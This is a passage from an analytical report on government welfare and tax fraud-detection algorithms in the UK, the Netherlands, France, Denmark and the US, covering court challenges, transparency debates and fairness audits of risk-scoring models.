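Two Acts passed that year change what departments may do. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets DWP require banks to search for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as savings above the legal limit. IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026) explains that DWP does not see full bank statements. The National Audit Office reported that the government expected the legislation to save £1.5 billion by 2029-30.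 In a May 2026 statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), ministers argued that finding overpayments earlier would keep claimants out of debt.

That argument has some merit, because some people received Robodebt demands for money paid five years earlier. But an account above the savings limit may hold money that benefit rules temporarily ignore, such as the proceeds of a house sale. The claimant can usually explain this in a single message if DWP asks before suspending the payment.

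The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers automated decisions more generally. British law had mostly prohibited significant decisions made by software alone. The new Act permits them more widely, but keeps tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and have a human intervene. Trendall describes the Public Law Project's plans to help people use these rights.

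The rights apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". DWP says a caseworker always decides on an advance, so a rejected claimant would have none of these rights unless the caseworker's review was too superficial to count. That is hard for outsiders to judge, because DWP doesn't publish how often caseworkers overrule the model. The Act could therefore give more protection to someone rejected openly by a computer than to someone rejected by a hurried official acting on the computer's referral.

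### Case reviews and the 2026 test

Far more people go through Targeted Case Review, DWP's programme for checking existing Universal Credit claims. Until recently DWP chose these cases by simple rules or at random. An agent asks for evidence, gives the claimant two weeks to send it, and then interviews them by phone. DWP may suspend payments if the claimant misses the deadline. Some agents work for a contractor and must refer any decision about entitlement to DWP staff.

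In 2024-25 agents reviewed 924,000 claims and found 20% of them incorrect, compared with the 24% DWP had expected. About 739,000 people therefore went through a review although their payments were right. A random sample of claims for DWP's annual statistics also found 24% incorrect, which suggests that choosing claims at random might have found more errors. DWP replies that the random sample includes errors as small as 10p, while the reviews look for larger ones. This explanation is reasonable, and DWP could test it by counting only errors above, say, £50 in both.

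DWP estimates that the reviews saved £581 million up to March 2025, including future overpayments prevented, and cost about £358 million. That is roughly £505 saved and £311 spent per review. The effect on claimants is harder to measure. *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (Disability News Service, December 2026) reports that DWP reviewed a woman several times despite knowing about her history of suicidal thoughts.

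An MP asked DWP how many claims its machine-learning models had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP replied on 22 October 2026 that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave none of the figures requested. The reply is consistent with the use of the advances model, which refers requests to caseworkers, not investigators.

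The following month, a disclosure to MPs showed that DWP was testing a model on live claims to choose cases for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP said staff will make all the decisions, and that researchers warned some claimants could be disadvantaged. The model may be one that the National Audit Office had described a year earlier as in development. Agents who suspect fraud during a review pass the case to investigators, so a claimant selected by the model could still end up under investigation.

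A good model could spare many people a review. If it raised the share of reviews that find an error from 20% to 40%, DWP could find the same 185,000 incorrect claims with 462,000 reviews, half as many as in 2024-25. But DWP has thousands of review agents and a target of saving £13.6 billion from the programme by March 2030, so it may well do the same number of reviews to look for more errors. DWP already reviews some claims at random. By scoring those claims too, it could estimate how many errors the model misses and how often it flags people whose payments are correct.

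## Court challenges to secret scores in the Netherlands and France

Britain's benefits department says that publishing more about its advances model could help criminals. Dutch and French agencies have given a similar reason for keeping their systems secret, and campaigners challenged both systems in court. In February 2020 campaigners won their case against SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government databases to produce reports on people at higher risk of fraud. The case against the French family benefits agency's risk score began in October 2024, and there is no public sign of a ruling as of early December 2026.

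### How SyRI worked

SyRI is short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or risk indication system. It grew out of a 2003 agreement between several Dutch agencies to exchange data, and a change in the law in 2013 let more agencies take part. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, objected that the plans set hardly any limit on the personal data the system could use. The government largely ignored their objections, and parliament passed the legislation without debate, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2021).

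Each SyRI project brought together several public bodies, such as the tax authority, the police, welfare agencies and municipalities. They and the social affairs ministry chose a risk model, a set of signs of possible fraud. The public bodies sent their data to the Information Bureau, a foundation that replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, merged the files and compared them with the risk model. It restored the identities of the people who looked suspicious and sent their records to the ministry. The ministry looked for connections between these cases, and the participating bodies received a risk report on each person considered worth investigating.

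The government gave a few examples of what a risk model might contain. Two people who live together but report different addresses may be claiming too much, because Dutch couples can get more if they live apart. A sharp rise in someone's bank balance within a year may point to hidden assets, but it could also come from an inheritance, so an official would have to check. Having several garages and a history of owning several vehicles may also point to hidden assets. The government kept the real risk models secret, along with the software that applied them and the ministry's method of connecting cases. It refused to tell even parliament, because it feared the information would get out and help fraudsters avoid detection.

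### The judgment of February 2020

Six organisations sued the state, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and FNV, a large trade union confederation. Dutch judges may test an Act of Parliament against human rights treaties but not against the Dutch constitution. The district court in The Hague therefore applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

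Under Article 8, a state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate purpose and is necessary in a democratic society. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate purpose and that it made sense to use new technology for it. The court then assessed necessity by asking whether the legislation struck a "fair balance" between detecting fraud and protecting privacy, drawing on principles from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

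The interference was large. The legislation allowed agencies to use 17 categories of data, each of which could hold a great deal of information. The court also found that a risk report significantly affected the person it named, although it had no legal effect by itself.

The safeguards were weak by comparison. The court held that people must reasonably be able to track their personal data, but the legislation did not require anyone to tell residents that a project had processed their records, or that a risk report named them. It also did not specify which facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk. The state told the judges nothing about the risk models, the software or the ministry's analysis beyond what it had already published. The court concluded that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to show that the interference was necessary.

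Agencies had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods, and the court also saw a risk that it would unintentionally link people to fraud because of low social status or an immigrant background. The GDPR requires organisations to collect data for a specific purpose and use no more than they need, but the SyRI legislation let agencies analyse almost any kind of data. The state had assessed the privacy risks of the legislation as a whole before the GDPR applied, but could not explain why it had not done the same for each project, of which there seem to have been only five. The court found a breach of Article 8 and declared the SyRI legislation unlawful.

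The state probably lost the case because of its secrecy. It had to justify the interference, but it withheld the evidence that might have done so. The judges could not tell whether the indicators were sensible or the error rates low.

### What the court left undecided

The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and it had no figures on how many people SyRI wrongly flagged. It also couldn't determine what kind of technology SyRI was. The campaigners called it a dragnet, while the state said it only compared existing files. The judges saw no sign that agencies had used machine learning to develop risk profiles, but noted that the legislation allowed it. They declined to decide whether a risk report was the kind of fully automated decision that the GDPR mostly prohibits.

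The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI, which seems never to have uncovered much fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the judgment has few formal consequences for other systems, because it concerned only the SyRI legislation and depended heavily on that legislation's lack of transparency. A similar system might survive a court challenge if the state disclosed more about it. The judgment did not cover the tax authority's childcare benefits model, although that model was by then known to have harmed far more people.

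The reasoning is also less useful against a system that is open but harsh. Australia's income averaging was simple enough for welfare groups to explain to a minister, so a court concerned mainly with secrecy would have had few grounds to object to it.

### The French family benefits score

France's national family benefits fund, Cnaf, and its local offices pay 13.8 million households a month. The payments include family allowances, housing aid, disability benefits and the minimum income benefit, known as RSA. According to Dubois, Paris and Weill (2018), Cnaf began promoting data mining against fraud in 2010. Cnaf uses a score to rank households by their risk of having been overpaid, and staff use it to choose some of the files they check.

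According to Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), local offices made 31.5 million checks in 2024, of which 92% were automatic corrections based on data from other organisations. The score led to 166,000 checks, which Cnaf describes as less than 1% of the total. These were about 6% of the checks carried out by staff, but a much larger share of home visits and other on-site checks, the most intrusive kind. Cnaf's figures for on-site checks don't quite agree. It says that the score accounted for 46% of the 91,000 on-site checks, or about 42,000, but also that a third of the checks prompted by the score took place on site, which would be about 55,000.

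Only 7% of the checks prompted by the score ended in a finding of fraud, but Cnaf designed the score to predict overpayments of at least €600 that have built up over at least six months, whatever the cause. In a random sample of households, 18% had such an overpayment. Checking 166,000 households at random would therefore have found about 30,000 of them, and the score needs to do much better than that to justify concentrating checks on particular groups.

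Random checks are a serious alternative. According to minutes published by Cnaf (2025), a working group of its ethics committee was warned that the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to abandon such targeting or justify it very rigorously. Cnaf will find it hard to avoid a debate on random selection, according to the same minutes.

The target also leaves out underpayments, although these make up a quarter of the money corrected through checks. Cnaf (2025) told its ethics committee that claimants or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments without such targeting, compared with 40% of overpayments. Leaving out underpayments is a reasonable way to use scarce staff, but it makes households that have received too little less likely to get a check that would help them.

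### What the older code revealed

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained the code of versions used between 2010 and 2018 through legal proceedings, according to the trade union CGT Finances. Cnaf refused to release the version then in use, arguing that fraudsters who identified the criteria could put together fraudulent files, which would endanger public security.

The campaigners found that the score rose for households that had a low income, were out of work, or received RSA or disability benefits. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) also objects to the treatment of single parents. The plaintiffs in the later court case argue that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination, presumably because most single parents are women.

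Anyone with the code can calculate the score of an invented household, then change one detail to see how the score changes. This can show that a disability benefit raises the score. Finding out how many disabled people were checked needlessly, or whether the score was wrong about them more often than about others, requires the results of real checks.

Cnaf replies that French law allows the use of characteristics such as disability or family situation if the aim is legitimate and the means are necessary and appropriate. Its director, Nicolas Grivel, told the ethics committee that benefits depend on what claimants declare, which leads to errors and fraud. According to minutes from Cnaf (2025), fraud weakens the system at the expense of people who need it, and claimants are victims too when someone steals their identity.

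This argument has some merit. A household on RSA has to declare its income every quarter, so it has more chances to make a mistake than one that receives only a family allowance. But the mistakes arise partly from complicated rules, and it seems unfair that people subject to the most complicated rules also face the most checks. Since March 2025, Cnaf has filled in the quarterly income forms across the country with data from employers and other bodies, which prevents errors without flagging anyone. Cnaf (2026) reports that a year later, claimants were accepting 96% of the forms without asking for changes. Cnaf also planned to leave at least 24 months between checks on the same household from March 2026, up from 12 or 18.

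### The new model and the court case

Cnaf replaced the score in January 2026 and published the new version on 15 January. The published description explains the variables and gives their weights. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature of a household and converts the total into a probability. Cnaf trained it on 12,000 randomly selected files, which avoids the usual problem of training on cases that investigators already considered suspicious. The weights stay fixed for several years.

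The new model's score rises if a household receives RSA or the in-work benefit, has children over 19, includes a partner who doesn't work, or has maintenance payments. It falls if income exceeds one and a half times the minimum wage. Cnaf excluded sex, address, nationality, the results of earlier checks and what it calls behavioural data, such as how often people log in, phone or exchange documents with their local office. It would keep a sensitive feature if the benefit rules could explain its link with overpayments. Disability benefits passed that test but were later left out because they did not improve the prediction enough, so a future version could bring them back.

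Poorer households still get higher scores, other things being equal. Maintenance payments could also raise separated parents' scores, even though the model does not use sex. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) states that an internal Cnaf study from 2025 recognised discriminatory effects. According to a February 2026 brief by La Quadrature du Net, the study covered both the old and new models.

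Fifteen organisations led by La Quadrature du Net filed the case on 15 October 2024 with the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argue that the score breaches data protection law and the prohibition of discrimination, and they want the court to ban it. In October 2025 the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, sent the court an opinion that also found discrimination, according to the campaigners. Ten more organisations had joined the case by January 2026. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer would apply across the EU. The written phase was due to close at the end of January, and the plaintiffs expected a hearing in the spring.

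The new model may complicate the case, because the plaintiffs challenged a decision made in 2024, when the old model was in use. La Quadrature du Net asked for the old model's code on 28 January 2026, and Cnaf had not replied by the time of the February brief. The campaigners say Cnaf was still defending the secrecy of its current code in a court filing five days after publishing the new version.

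Publishing the code also leaves other ways of choosing people undisclosed. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate lawsuit over checks that local offices carry out at the request of the police. The group says that there are several thousand of these checks a year, and that the police need only suspect someone and don't have to give a reason.

### Whether disclosure would help fraudsters

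The argument for secrecy depends on three claims: that fraudsters would learn something useful from publication, that they could easily change whatever the system measures, and that the harm from extra fraud would outweigh the gain in accountability. Each claim is more convincing for some systems than for others.

Fraudsters already know some of what agencies want to hide. Anyone who pretends to live apart from a partner to get a higher benefit can guess that the authorities compare addresses. Criminals can also submit many false claims and see which ones succeed. They are less likely to guess an exact threshold or the weight of a particular feature, and publishing these details would save them the work of finding out.

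How cheaply they could use this knowledge depends on the input:

- **Age:** A real claimant can't become older or younger, and official records usually show the date of birth. A criminal with a thousand stolen identities can choose those of the safest age, so publishing the weight given to age would help identity thieves more than ordinary claimants.
- **Children:** Leaving a child off the form may lower the score but can also lower the benefit. Inventing one requires false documents and creates another record that officials can check.
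- **Benefits and income:** A household can avoid the extra risk points for RSA by not claiming RSA, which defeats the purpose. Declaring a higher income has a similar drawback.
- **Late declarations:** Anyone can start filing on time at almost no cost. If a score counted lateness, publication would let fraudsters avoid those points, though it would also encourage honest people to file on time.
- **Bank balances:** People hiding money can often keep it in cash or spread it over several accounts. Publishing the exact rise that triggers a flag would help them do it.

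Secrecy is most defensible for exact thresholds and for traces that criminals leave by habit, such as one bank account used for many claims. It is hard to defend for characteristics that people can't change, which often raise concerns about discrimination. Cnaf excluded log-ins and phone calls from its new model, which removed some of the inputs that would have been easiest to manipulate. This probably made the new model safer to publish, so its publication doesn't prove that Cnaf could have released the old code without risk.

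According to Cnaf, the score led to roughly 11,600 fraud findings in 2024, or 26% of the agency's total. If publishing the score's criteria allowed a fifth of those fraudsters to escape, Cnaf would miss about 2,300 cases a year, or 5% of the total. The loss could be larger if knowing the criteria tempted more people to cheat. But most of the score's checks concern people who have not committed fraud. People who have misunderstood a form don't know they have made a mistake, so they have no reason to evade the score. If they learned which situations often cause overpayments, they might check and correct their own declarations.

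Accountability cannot be measured in euros, so the comparison remains a judgement. But the French case shows that accountability has practical value, since the campaigners needed the code to identify the weight given to disability.

### How much to disclose, and to whom

Agencies can disclose a system in several degrees, and the arguments for secrecy apply to them very unevenly.

| What the agency discloses | What it allows others to find out | Help to fraudsters |
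|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Whom to ask about it and whether the law permits it | Almost none |
| The inputs | Whether it uses facts such as nationality or disability | Little for fixed characteristics, more for habits |
| The error rates, overall and by group | How often it flags innocent people, and who they are | Almost none |
| The code and weights | How each input changes the score | Some, especially if thresholds are included |
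| Everything, but only to a court or auditor | Whether the system works as claimed on real cases | None unless someone leaks it |

Publishing error rates benefits the public most and carries the least risk, provided the agency also publishes what it counts as a correct flag. A loose definition, like the one Britain's benefits department uses, can make a system look more accurate than it is.

Confidential access for a court or auditor would have met most of the Dutch government's objection to publishing its risk models in the SyRI case, because the judges could have examined them in private. But claimants and their lawyers can't challenge evidence they haven't seen, and everyone else has to trust the auditor, so confidential access works better as an addition to public error rates than as a replacement for them.

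Amnesty International spent two years investigating the fraud models of Udbetaling Danmark, Denmark's national benefits agency. Its researchers interviewed officials and claimants, filed freedom of information requests and used documents that the newsroom Lighthouse Reports had already obtained. The agency gave them redacted descriptions of some models but refused a joint audit with full access to the code and data. It said the data were too sensitive and details of the models would help fraudsters, according to Amnesty's account in GIJN's *How We Did It*.

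The documents were enough to reveal some questionable inputs. One model, called Really Single, predicts whether people who claim extra money for living alone actually have a partner. It considers "unusual" or "atypical" living arrangements, which the law doesn't clearly define. Amnesty argues it could single out people with more than two children or several generations under one roof. A chart of each input's influence showed that housing and residency weighed heavily. Another model scores people's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area, which covers the EU and three of its neighbours.

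Amnesty called this discriminatory, though the Danish authorities disputed parts of its findings. The inputs are good reason for concern, but the researchers couldn't measure how often each model wrongly flagged migrants compared with other people. When they asked for results by demographic group, the agency said it didn't hold the demographic data and continually overwrote its records of high-risk cases. Without those records, even an auditor with complete access to the code couldn't have checked the agency's past flags.

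## Fairness audits in Amsterdam and at the US tax agency

Some auditors have had far more information than Amnesty's researchers had in Denmark. Amsterdam tested a welfare model for bias before and during a live trial, then abandoned the model in 2023. Economists found that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't record race. An audit of Dutch checks on student grants led to a government apology and a €61 million compensation plan.

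### Three measures of fairness

An auditor first has to choose a definition of fairness. Equal flag rates mean that the system flags the same share of people in every group. Equal false positive rates mean that it flags the same share of innocent people in every group. Equal precision means that a flag is equally likely to be correct in every group.

All three sound reasonable, but they conflict when groups differ in base rate. Rearranging the formula for precision gives the false positive rate *f* in terms of the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the precision *p*:

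$$f = \frac{b\,d\,(1-p)}{(1-b)\,p}$$

The table applies this to two groups of 10,000 people, with a detection rate of 60% and precision of 50% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 5% |
| Real cases flagged | 600 of 1,000 | 300 of 500 |
| Innocent people flagged | 600 of 9,000 | 300 of 9,500 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| Share of the whole group flagged | 12% | 6% |

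An investigator can give every flag the same weight, because half the flags in each group are correct. But an innocent person in group A is about twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in group B. The agency could close that gap by flagging 633 innocent people in group B instead of 300, but this would help nobody and cut precision there to 32%. It could instead set a stricter threshold for group A, but it would miss more of that group's real cases. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the system makes no mistakes.

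The base rates may themselves be wrong. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 people, 5% of whom commit fraud, but investigators randomly check 20% of group A and only 10% of group B. They will find about 100 fraudsters in group A and 50 in group B. If an analyst treats everyone else as honest, group A will appear to have twice as much fraud. An auditor relying on the same records as the model will conclude that group A deserves its higher scores. Investigators can also be stricter with some groups, treating a missing document as fraud in one file and as an oversight in another. Randomly checking the same share of each group corrects the uneven checking but not the uneven strictness.

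Comparing flag rates avoids this difficulty because an auditor can measure them without knowing who is guilty. But an auditor can't tell from a difference in flag rates alone whether the system is treating a group unfairly or finding more real cases in it.

### Smart Check's design and its critics

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers were already screening every welfare application and sending suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted software to take over the first screening, so that investigators would get fewer applications and a larger share of those would contain errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes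 Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports.

The model used 15 inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses the applicant had on file. The final version left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The developers chose a type of model that shows how each input affects the score. The model flagged applications scoring above 0.56 for investigation. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national register, describes a review process in which one employee would check whether the flag made sense, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit. The city also planned training and written instructions to prevent automation bias.

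The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged around 7% of people. The city admitted that these labels depended partly on personal judgement.

City staff presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, summarises its objections. The council thought it was discriminatory to treat year of birth, then one of the inputs, as a sign of risk. It thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency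 or democratic control.

The city dropped age and some other inputs, which answered only the first objection, and continued the project. Paul de Koning, a consultant who later managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. He may have been right. Members of the elected city council learned of the project after years of development, in the month the pilot was due to launch.

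### The first bias test and the correction

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts then re-examined the ones it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows the figures Lighthouse Reports gives for the original model. A wrong flag is one on an application that didn't need investigating.

| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
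| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and slightly biased against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. Both shares are far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged, so either the sample was unusual or the reviewers applied a looser standard.

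Amsterdam had chosen the second measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged foreigners about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

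The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. Their bias was the opposite of the model's, as they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Without this comparison, the city might have assumed that dropping the model would make the process neutral.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. In the standard version of this method, the weight of a case depends on its group *g* and its label *c*:

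$$w = \frac{P(g)\,P(c)}{P(g \text{ and } c)}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 training files, half of them labelled worth investigating. If 200 files belong to non-Western applicants and nationality made no difference, about 100 of those would carry the label. If 120 actually carry it, each of them gets a weight of 100/120, or 0.83, and each of the other 80 gets 100/80, or 1.25. The model therefore learns from data in which nationality and the label are unrelated.

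After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the difference in precision between Dutch and other nationals grew, as did the difference in false positive rates between parents and people without children, a gap the city hadn't tested for. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

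Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied such side effects in 3,000 simulated datasets modelled on health care. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases between two groups. When the group with more real cases was a minority, however, about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in that group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Reweighting can also move errors around without reducing them in welfare checks, although the harm differs because a missed diagnosis hurts the patient, while a missed error on a welfare form may suit the applicant. The simulations also assumed correct labels. If Amsterdam's investigators had judged migrants too harshly in the past, reweighting may have undone some of that bias.

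Goedhart, a researcher who worked with Amsterdam, had given the city a related warning in 2020. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* reports Goedhart's conclusions that fairness formulas "don't always deliver on their promises" and that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

### The live pilot and the decision to stop

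The city piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Sources give start dates ranging from March to June. The model was now biased in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot produced more investigations, but the share of investigations that found a problem barely changed. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The two accounts may rest on different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving no direct comparison, while MIT Technology Review describes a human reviewing the same applications.

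Some of the extra flags arose because the model was trained on files in which problems were common, and the city then applied it to applicants among whom they were much rarer. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it wouldn't necessarily have removed the differences between groups.

Those differences may partly reflect chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, women would have 22% more wrong flags. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise about one time in six. The same percentage gap would be less likely to arise by chance if there were more wrong flags. The city called its bias analysis inconclusive, which was a good reason to run a longer test but not evidence that the model was fair.

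The project team asked for about one more year. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the work because the city could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

This left screening to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to them was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Stopping still seems right, because the model had not clearly reduced needless investigations, which was its main purpose. But the city now knew how to measure the caseworkers' errors and should have continued doing so.

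Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, objected that balancing errors between migrants and Dutch people doesn't guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in one part of the city. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) found a similar gap in a hiring system at Barcelona's public employment agency. Outcomes for men and women were almost the same overall, but women aged 46 to 55 fared markedly worse. Checking every combination of traits soon leaves too few people in each group. De Zwart also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

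### Rotterdam's earlier model

Rotterdam had scored its welfare recipients with much less caution. Its model used each person's address, mental health history and even hobbies, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. Reporters spent two years trying to obtain the model, its code and its training data. They found that the model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language wasn't Dutch, among others. The city told them it had never tested for such bias, and eventually suspended the model.

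Algorithm Register's *Reexamining benefit recipients* states that the algorithm was used only to invite people to an interview, and that an employee then decided whether they were entitled to the benefit. This is milder than Michigan's automatic penalties. But if the invitations went mainly to some groups, those groups still faced most of the checks, however fair the interviewer was.

### How economists measured race in tax audits

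*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines about 148 million American tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits of them. In these audits, the IRS checked whether people had paid the right tax or qualified for the credits they claimed. The researchers got access to the records through a partnership with the Treasury, and some of the researchers worked there or at the IRS.

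The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. A Census Bureau file, for example, shows what share of people with a given surname are Black. The researchers combined the three pieces of information using Bayes' rule, assuming that they are independent among people of the same race. That assumption is doubtful, so they checked the results against about 2.5 million taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in North Carolina's voter records.

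Treating a taxpayer's probability of being Black as their actual race can distort the gap in audit rates between groups, so the researchers calculated the gap in two ways. The first counts a taxpayer with an 80% probability of being Black as 80% Black and 20% non-Black when averaging audit rates. The second fits a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities and takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%.

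An invented example shows how the true value can lie between the two results. Two neighbourhoods are the same size, one 80% Black and the other 20% Black, and the only evidence of a person's race is where they live.

| | 80% Black neighbourhood | 20% Black neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate, Black residents | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Audit rate, other residents | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Audit rate, everyone | 2.0% | 0.8% |

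The true gap across both neighbourhoods is 1.68 percentage points, but a researcher sees only the bottom row. The first method gives 0.72 points because it mixes the two races within each neighbourhood. The second gives 2.0 points because it attributes the whole difference between the neighbourhoods to race, although everyone in the first neighbourhood faces more audits. The true gap lies between the two estimates as long as both kinds of error run in these directions, as they did in the North Carolina data.

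The two methods give national gaps of 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which imply that the IRS audited between 1.2% and 1.7% of Black taxpayers and about 0.4% of others. Saying that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others sounds more alarming than the gap in percentage points, but both describe the same data. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows that when an agency fills a limited number of places from the top of a ranking, the ratio between groups can grow without limit as places become scarcer. A gap of one percentage point still means many extra audits across millions of people, so fairness auditors should report both figures.

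### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more

Much of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. In 2014, 19% of taxpayers claimed it, but around 40% of audits in recent years have concerned such claims. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, which explains part of the gap. But Black claimants were also 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black claimants made 21% of the claims and faced 43% of the audits.

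About three-quarters of the audited EITC returns came from a program that applies rules and risk scores without an examiner reviewing the selection. The IRS conducted 94% of its audits of claimants by mail. It opened about two-thirds of them before paying the refund, and withheld the refund until the audit ended. If a taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS generally rejects the claim. A score could therefore leave people without money they needed before anyone had examined their evidence.

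The researchers couldn't publish the IRS's model, so they built their own models and tested them on 71,878 returns that the agency had audited at random. In these simulations, the model's target appeared to be a major cause of the gap. The IRS had designed its main program for EITC audits to find wrongly claimed credits rather than all unpaid tax.

Suppose one claimant hides business income and owes $6,000, of which $1,500 is overclaimed credit. Another owes $3,000, all of it overclaimed credit, after claiming for a nephew who lived elsewhere for most of the year. A model that targets overclaimed credits ranks the second claimant higher, even though the first owes twice as much. In the researchers' data, the claimants with the most unpaid tax were disproportionately non-Black business owners, while Black claimants appeared more likely to break the complicated rules on who may claim a child.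 When the simulated model targeted all unpaid tax, it selected Black claimants less often than others.

The target explained only part of the gap. The IRS audited Black claimants even more often than their rate of overclaiming would imply, possibly because its data on child custody and parenthood predicted errors better for some groups than for others, though the researchers describe this evidence as suggestive. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the IRS has historically used an algorithm that predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported. If the target is simply yes or no, a $300 error counts as much as a $30,000 one.

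Changing the target would make each audit more expensive, because auditing a business takes more work than asking for a child's school records by post. But Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS would detect more unpaid tax with the same number of audited EITC claimants. The change would therefore improve both fairness and revenue, and the main obstacle was the cost of examiners' time.

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial findings also suggested higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits focused on the EITC and similar credits, and would change how it selected them. Fewer of these audits should shrink the overall gap, but the gap among EITC claimants could persist if the model kept the same target. The IRS would need to repeat the study on newer returns to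 show whether that gap has closed.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

Dutch students who lived away from their parents could get a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023 the education agency, DUO, looked for students who only pretended to have moved out. It gave each student a risk score of up to 180 points based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents scored higher. Staff then used the resulting risk categories to choose whom to investigate.

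A student's distance from home is a plausible clue to fraud, since a false address nearby is convenient. DUO had much less reason to treat vocational students as more dishonest than university students. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) say in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that the method lacked justification. DUO used it to score more than 350,000 students over the years.

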